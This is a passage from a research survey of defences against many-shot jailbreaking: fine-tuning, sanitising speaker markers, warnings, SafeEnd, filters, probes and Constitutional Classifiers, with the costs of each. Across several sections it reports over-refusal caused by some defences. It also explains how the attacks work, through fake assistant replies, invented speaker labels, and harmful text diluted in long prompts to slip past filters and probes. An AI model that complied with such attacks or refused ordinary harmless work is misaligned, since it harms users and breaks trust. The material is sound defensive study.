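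The first defence, input sanitisation, needs no training. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. The company running the model can delete these markers from user input, so an attacker has to make up other speaker labels. The model may then be less likely to treat the attacker's fake replies as its own past behaviour.

The second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which an assistant insulted the user or answered harmful questions 8 to 65 times before giving a proper final reply. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used invented labels. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, meant to preserve the model's ability to chat and to learn from examples.

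They tested the model on 100 attacks from each of four sets. Two sets resembled the training attacks, and the other two contained harmful requests from different sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the average of their verdicts after 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
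|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, as in training | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sanitisation was enough to stop almost all answers to harmful requests, but it did much less against insults. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets.

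The slopes in the next table are the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means that adding examples still makes the unwanted answer more likely, while a positive slope means that it makes the answer less likely.

| Test set | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, as in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
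| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Sanitisation flattened the curve for harmful requests but not for insults, where the slope was −0.013 with or without it. Fine-tuning removed the downward slope in three of the four sets. Oddly, the exception was the set of harmful requests most like the training data, where the curve still sloped down, though only half as steeply as with sanitisation. Adding sanitisation to fine-tuning didn't flatten that curve further, but in the other three sets it made the unwanted answers less likely with the longest prompts.

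Larger models may benefit less from sanitisation. With Claude 2.0, changing the speaker labels did not slow the rate at which the attack grew stronger with more examples, and it even seemed to make the attack more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attack partly because it was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels.

The fine-tuning did little harm to the model's ordinary abilities:

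- The model refused fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and it refused truly harmful ones at least as often as before.
- It learned to label strings of ones and zeros as odd or even just as well as the original, from 1 to 64 examples and no instructions. This is better evidence than the 2024 study offered that a model can resist harmful examples and still learn from useful ones.
- On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.73 against the original's 7.85, which is not a significant difference.
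- In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original's replies in more than half of the comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in about a fifth. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw one reply at a time, they found no significant difference in appropriateness.

A variant that also trained the model on the invented assistant's replies flattened the curves even more. Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned this variant because it could have taught the model to produce the harmful text. They also tried activation steering, which was either too weak to help or disrupted normal use of the prompt.

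### How far this result extends

The experiment disproves the claim that fine-tuning can only raise the intercept. It doesn't show that a fine-tuned model stays safe in much longer prompts, because no test used more than 48 examples, and the training attacks contained up to 49 for harmful questions and up to 65 for insults. Anil's group ran a harder test, training on prompts with up to ten examples and testing on prompts with up to 30.

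Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference mainly to the invented labels in their training data. They write that without these labels, the model did not generalize beyond its training set. But the studies also used different models, and the longer training attacks may have mattered as much as the labels. Settling this would require training one model on short attacks and another on long ones, then testing both on attacks much longer than either was trained on. Nobody has published that comparison.

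For the test set whose slope stayed negative, they project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. The projection is rough because it assumes that failures begin at a certain negative log-likelihood. The original model with sanitised input was already below that level after 48 examples and still gave appropriate replies 99% of the time. They did not test longer prompts because they stated that the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B actually accepts 128,000, so other researchers could check the projection directly.

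Training on longer attacks might fix any failures that longer tests reveal, but training on prompts that fill a million-token window is expensive. A developer would therefore want evidence that resistance learned at one length carries over to longer prompts.

### Safety training for long contexts

Meta had tried similar training before Ackerman and Panickssery's work. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe demonstrations, and says this neutralised even attacks with 256 examples.

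Outside tests of the 8B model were less favourable. Before its extra fine-tuning, the model gave inappropriate replies to 45% of one set of harmful requests after 48 examples. Chen and colleagues also jailbroke it often, but Kim and colleagues rarely did. Meta's training may protect against some kinds of examples much better than others.

In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training carries over to longer prompts. They built a training set of 17,000 long prompts with safe replies. Some prompts contained only a harmful question, while in others part or all of the preceding text was harmful too, as in a many-shot attack. They trained six small open models on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, then gave them multiple-choice questions in which one option was a safe and relevant response.

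At 32,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B's share of safe choices rose from 51% to 67%, and the gain held at 15 points at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7 points at 32,000 tokens, but only 3 at 64,000 and 1 at 128,000. The test asked models to choose a safe option from a list, which is easier than refusing in free text. It also did not vary the number of harmful examples, so it can't show whether the exponent changed.

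Huang and colleagues also trained models on the same questions and answers without the long texts, mixed with ordinary long-context data. This gave a little over 60% of the improvement they got from mixing in the long safety data instead. Much of the benefit therefore came from the content of the questions, but short safety data could not fully replace long data.

Fine-tuning can also make a model too cautious. Chen and colleagues compared their own defence with two existing methods, MTSA and MUSE, which train models on harmful conversations with several turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, MTSA cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28%, and MUSE cut it to 25%. Both slightly lowered the model's scores on general tasks, and MUSE raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 9% to 28% on one test and from 8% to 17% on another.

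Some newer models resist harmful examples well without extra training. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four open models up to 128 examples and 1,404 harmful requests. As the share of harmful examples grew, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B complied more often, while the compliance of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed low and nearly constant. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained its model against many-shot attacks. But they counted refusals instead of measuring probabilities, and harmful answers can become more probable while the refusal count stays flat, as happened with Claude 2.0.

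OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage that changed how the model responds to examples. They held the number of harmful examples constant and added harmless ones. After supervised fine-tuning, adding 31 harmless examples raised the odds that the model would comply with a harmful request by a factor of about 1.4, according to their fitted formula. The effect was gone after DPO, a form of preference training, and did not return after reinforcement learning. DPO seems to have trained the model not to treat helping with ordinary requests as a reason to help with harmful ones. The finished model still complied more often as harmful examples replaced harmless ones, so this training removed only one of the ways examples weaken refusals.

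Dai and Patel also checked whether models keep learning from the examples while they refuse. They began every example answer with the word "Answer", and Llama 3.1 8B copied this opening in 87% of its refusals. It was still learning from the prompt, which fits the view that safety training leaves in-context learning intact. Gemma 4 31B almost never copied the opening when it refused, as if refusing overrode what it had picked up from the examples. It still began to comply when enough of the examples were harmful.

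## Warnings, filters and classifiers around the model

A company can also protect a model without changing its weights, by controlling its inputs and outputs. In the 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking, two short warnings in the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Newer classifiers that check the model's answers add only about 1% to the computing needed and have held up well in tests on a few dangerous topics. But these defences check one request or answer at a time, so they can't detect whether a model treats groups unequally.

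*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) groups defences by stage, from training to the finished answer. The first defences outside the model limit what the user may submit.

### Limits on what users can submit

The basic form of many-shot jailbreaking works only through developer interfaces, which let users write the assistant's side of the conversation. Developers need this feature to supply worked examples and to resend earlier turns of real conversations, so blocking it for everyone would also block much ordinary few-shot prompting.

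Restricting the interface helps only if a model treats its own earlier replies differently from text that looks like them. Some models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, responded differently to reckless advice depending on whether it was presented as an assistant's answers or as documents. But when Anil and colleagues replaced the usual speaker labels with unrelated words, the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the real ones within a few exchanges. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models can't reliably tell their own privileged text from a user's. The restriction therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, which may be why deleting speaker markers from user input worked best alongside fine-tuning.

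A company can also shorten the context window. Anil and colleagues call this the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but they rejected it because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Their results suggest the window would have to be very short. Claude 2.0 refused nearly all misuse requests after eight examples, which took up about 2,700 tokens. That is less than Llama 2's original window, which was itself too short to hold enough examples for sorting bank messages accurately.

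Even a 2,700-token limit would not stop every version of the attack. Eight examples were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users about half the time, and examples with one-word answers use few tokens. A developer with a narrow product can limit user input with less loss of usefulness. For example, a bank that sorts customer messages could fill most of the context window with its own examples and cap each customer's message at a few hundred tokens.

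### Refusal examples and warnings

The company can also add its own text to the prompt before the model sees it. Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of addition on Claude 2.0. In one, they placed 20 harmful questions before the attack, each with a refusal the model had given. In the other, they warned the model in a paragraph before the attack that the question might be a trick, and reminded it of its principles in one sentence after the attack.

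Against attacks with 205 harmful examples, the refusals cut the success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warnings cut it to 2%. The paper's main text describes the test requests as deceptive, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all the misuse categories. The 61% fits the appendix better, since Claude 2.0's success rate at this length averaged 59% across the four categories and was 73% for deception. The 2% is about five requests, roughly as many as the study's refusal classifier would get wrong, so the warnings may have stopped the attack almost completely.

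The refusals' weak effect is unsurprising, because the harmful examples outnumbered them ten to one. If each refusal cancelled one harmful example, the prompt would act like one with 185 harmful examples, and the earlier results imply a drop of only about three points. A defender could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack.

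The two additions differed in both position and content, so this test can't show which difference mattered. Chen and colleagues tested position alone by moving a single refusal example around the prompt. The table shows the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B for two sets of harmful requests.

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
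| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The same example had almost no effect at the start of the prompt but stopped nearly all attacks at the end. The simple Bayesian law can't explain this, because it multiplies the evidence from all the examples, so their order doesn't change the result. Models evidently give extra weight to the most recent text, at least when that text is a refusal.

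Chen and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the refusal moves the harmful request's activations back towards the region where the model refuses. A refusal placed after the request can't do this, because these models process text from left to right and later text can't change the activations of earlier text. It must instead affect how the model begins its reply. The model still answered most harmless requests, so it does not just copy the refusal. On two tests of excessive caution, its refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%.

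The defence, called SafeEnd, also kept the attack success rate at or below 4.2% in four models when prompts contained up to 256 harmful examples. It added about 0.05 seconds per request and slightly lowered scores on long-context tasks. There was less room for improvement in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where many-shot attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time without SafeEnd. All the attacks were existing methods, so the results don't show how well SafeEnd would work against an attack designed to defeat it.

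Anil and colleagues did not measure whether their warnings make the model worse for ordinary users. A warning that the next question may be a trick could make a bank's model treat customers' fraud reports as tricks. The survey *SoK* (2025) adds that the effect of such safety prompts depends heavily on their exact wording, so a developer can't assume a paraphrase would work as well.

### Filters on the prompt

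A filter is a separate model that reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. A filter that searches for a series of harmful examples can catch a standard many-shot attack, but it would miss failures caused by length. Harmless or even meaningless text was enough to make some models comply, so the only harmful part of the prompt may be one sentence at the end.

Filters are worse at detecting short harmful texts in longer passages. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid such texts in encyclopedia articles and tested 15 filters. On average, the filters detected 76% of the harmful texts in passages of 256 words but only 25% in those of about 32,000 words. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%.

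To test whether length alone was responsible, they also filled the whole passage with copies of the harmful text. Average detection then fell from 85% to 68%, a much smaller drop. Most of the problem was therefore that the harmful text made up a smaller share of the whole. A many-shot attack resembles the repeated version because most of its text is harmful, so filters should catch it more often than a single harmful request in a long harmless document.

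Chen, Wu and Hu reduced dilution by splitting the text into chunks and checking each one, which improved the average result of six filters by 22% across five benchmarks. But checking more chunks raises the chance of a false alarm. If a filter flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, it would flag 47% of harmless 64-chunk documents.

Google met a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations of the model they protect. Probes are cheap because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A simple probe gives each of the *n* tokens a score and takes the average:

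(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose a probe scores each token in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average is positive. Harmful tokens score +4 and all others score −1. A 100-token prompt with 40 harmful tokens averages +1, so the probe flags it. A 10,000-token prompt with the same 40 harmful tokens averages −0.98 and passes. If the probe used the highest score instead of the average, both prompts would score +4 and be flagged. Google's MultiMax probe computes several such maximums, each for a different learned feature, and adds them up.

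The best system used a probe and passed uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

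### Classifiers that judge the answer

A classifier that reads only the model's answer can work without recognizing the attack, because instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous whether the model wrote them because of 200 harmful examples, a very long prompt or some unknown trick. The classifier also has much less text to read than a filter on a million-token prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built on this principle, with a second classifier that checks prompts. A language model generated the classifiers' training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

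In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The most demanding human test used an earlier prototype. Paid testers attacked it for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for normal use.

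Sharma and colleagues write that the answer classifier particularly mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. The human tests support this only indirectly, since the most successful reports included no many-shot attacks. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers, so most of the reduction came from the prompt classifier.

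Some answers look harmless unless the reader knows the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and the answer together. To save computing power, they later put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, and finally a probe. The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

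| System | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Serious failures | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total extra cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain. If the final system had failed as often as the separate classifiers, testers would have expected about four serious failures in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

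The drop in refusals that Anthropic emphasizes, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares figures from different tests. In the comparison above, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

These results leave two gaps for many-shot prompts. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Claude 2.0 failed most often on requests involving deception. And when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, they cut the text off at 20,000 tokens, but the longest 2024 attacks had nearly 70,000. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, so a very long prompt might weaken it through dilution. A classifier that reads only the answer avoids this risk.

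### Safeguards in use in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch but more than Opus 5. Because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity, Anthropic accepted that the safeguards would still block some harmless uses.

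An average over all sessions is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder scientists, because it includes users who would probably never notice them, such as a customer asking for recipes. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards.

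OpenAI's classifiers also work in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic, and a classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these safeguards may mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse. OpenAI also says the model itself refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles harmful ones more safely.

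The next table compares the defences. The measurements come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the defences by strength.

| Defence | What it can stop | Main cost | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invented assistant replies | The basic attack | Developers lose a common way to give examples | Misaligned replies about 30 points rarer when Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the text as documents |
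| Shorter context window | Attacks that need many long examples | Less room for documents and useful examples | At most 1.2% success with 8 examples on Claude 2.0 |
| Refusal examples at the start | Few attacks | A longer prompt | 61% to 54% on Claude 2.0 |
| Warnings before and after | Nearly all the attacks in one test | Unknown | 61% to 2% on Claude 2.0 |
| Refusal example at the end | Most existing many-shot attacks | About 0.05 seconds and slightly more refusals | 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B |
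| Prompt filter | Prompts with a large share of harmful text | False alarms and extra computing | Detection of hidden harmful text fell from 76% to 25% as passages grew |
| Exchange classifier with probe | Harmful answers on chosen topics | About 1% more computing, 0.05% of traffic refused | 1 serious failure in 198,000 attempts |

### Why these filters miss unequal treatment

An answer classifier can catch some stereotypes. If a model answers that the nurse in an ambiguous sentence must be the woman, the mistake is visible in that one answer. A developer could train a classifier on such cases, although the systems described above screen for dangerous information.

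Unequal treatment is different because it is a pattern across many decisions. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, and the groups are equally creditworthy. Each refusal cites a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, and some of the refusals are correct. A classifier that reads one refusal can't tell whether the model would have approved the same application from someone in the other group. A more accurate classifier couldn't tell either, because the evidence isn't in the text it reads.

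The bank could run each application twice, changing only the applicant's group, and compare the answers. This would roughly double the computation required, and it would miss discrimination through incidental features such as message length. Alternatively, the bank could record its decisions and regularly compare approval and error rates between groups. But by the time it had enough cases to distinguish a real gap from chance, some applicants would already have received unfair decisions.

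Safety filters need the same kind of check, because their false alarms may affect some groups more than others. A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic could hide a much higher rate for people who write in a second language or a dialect.
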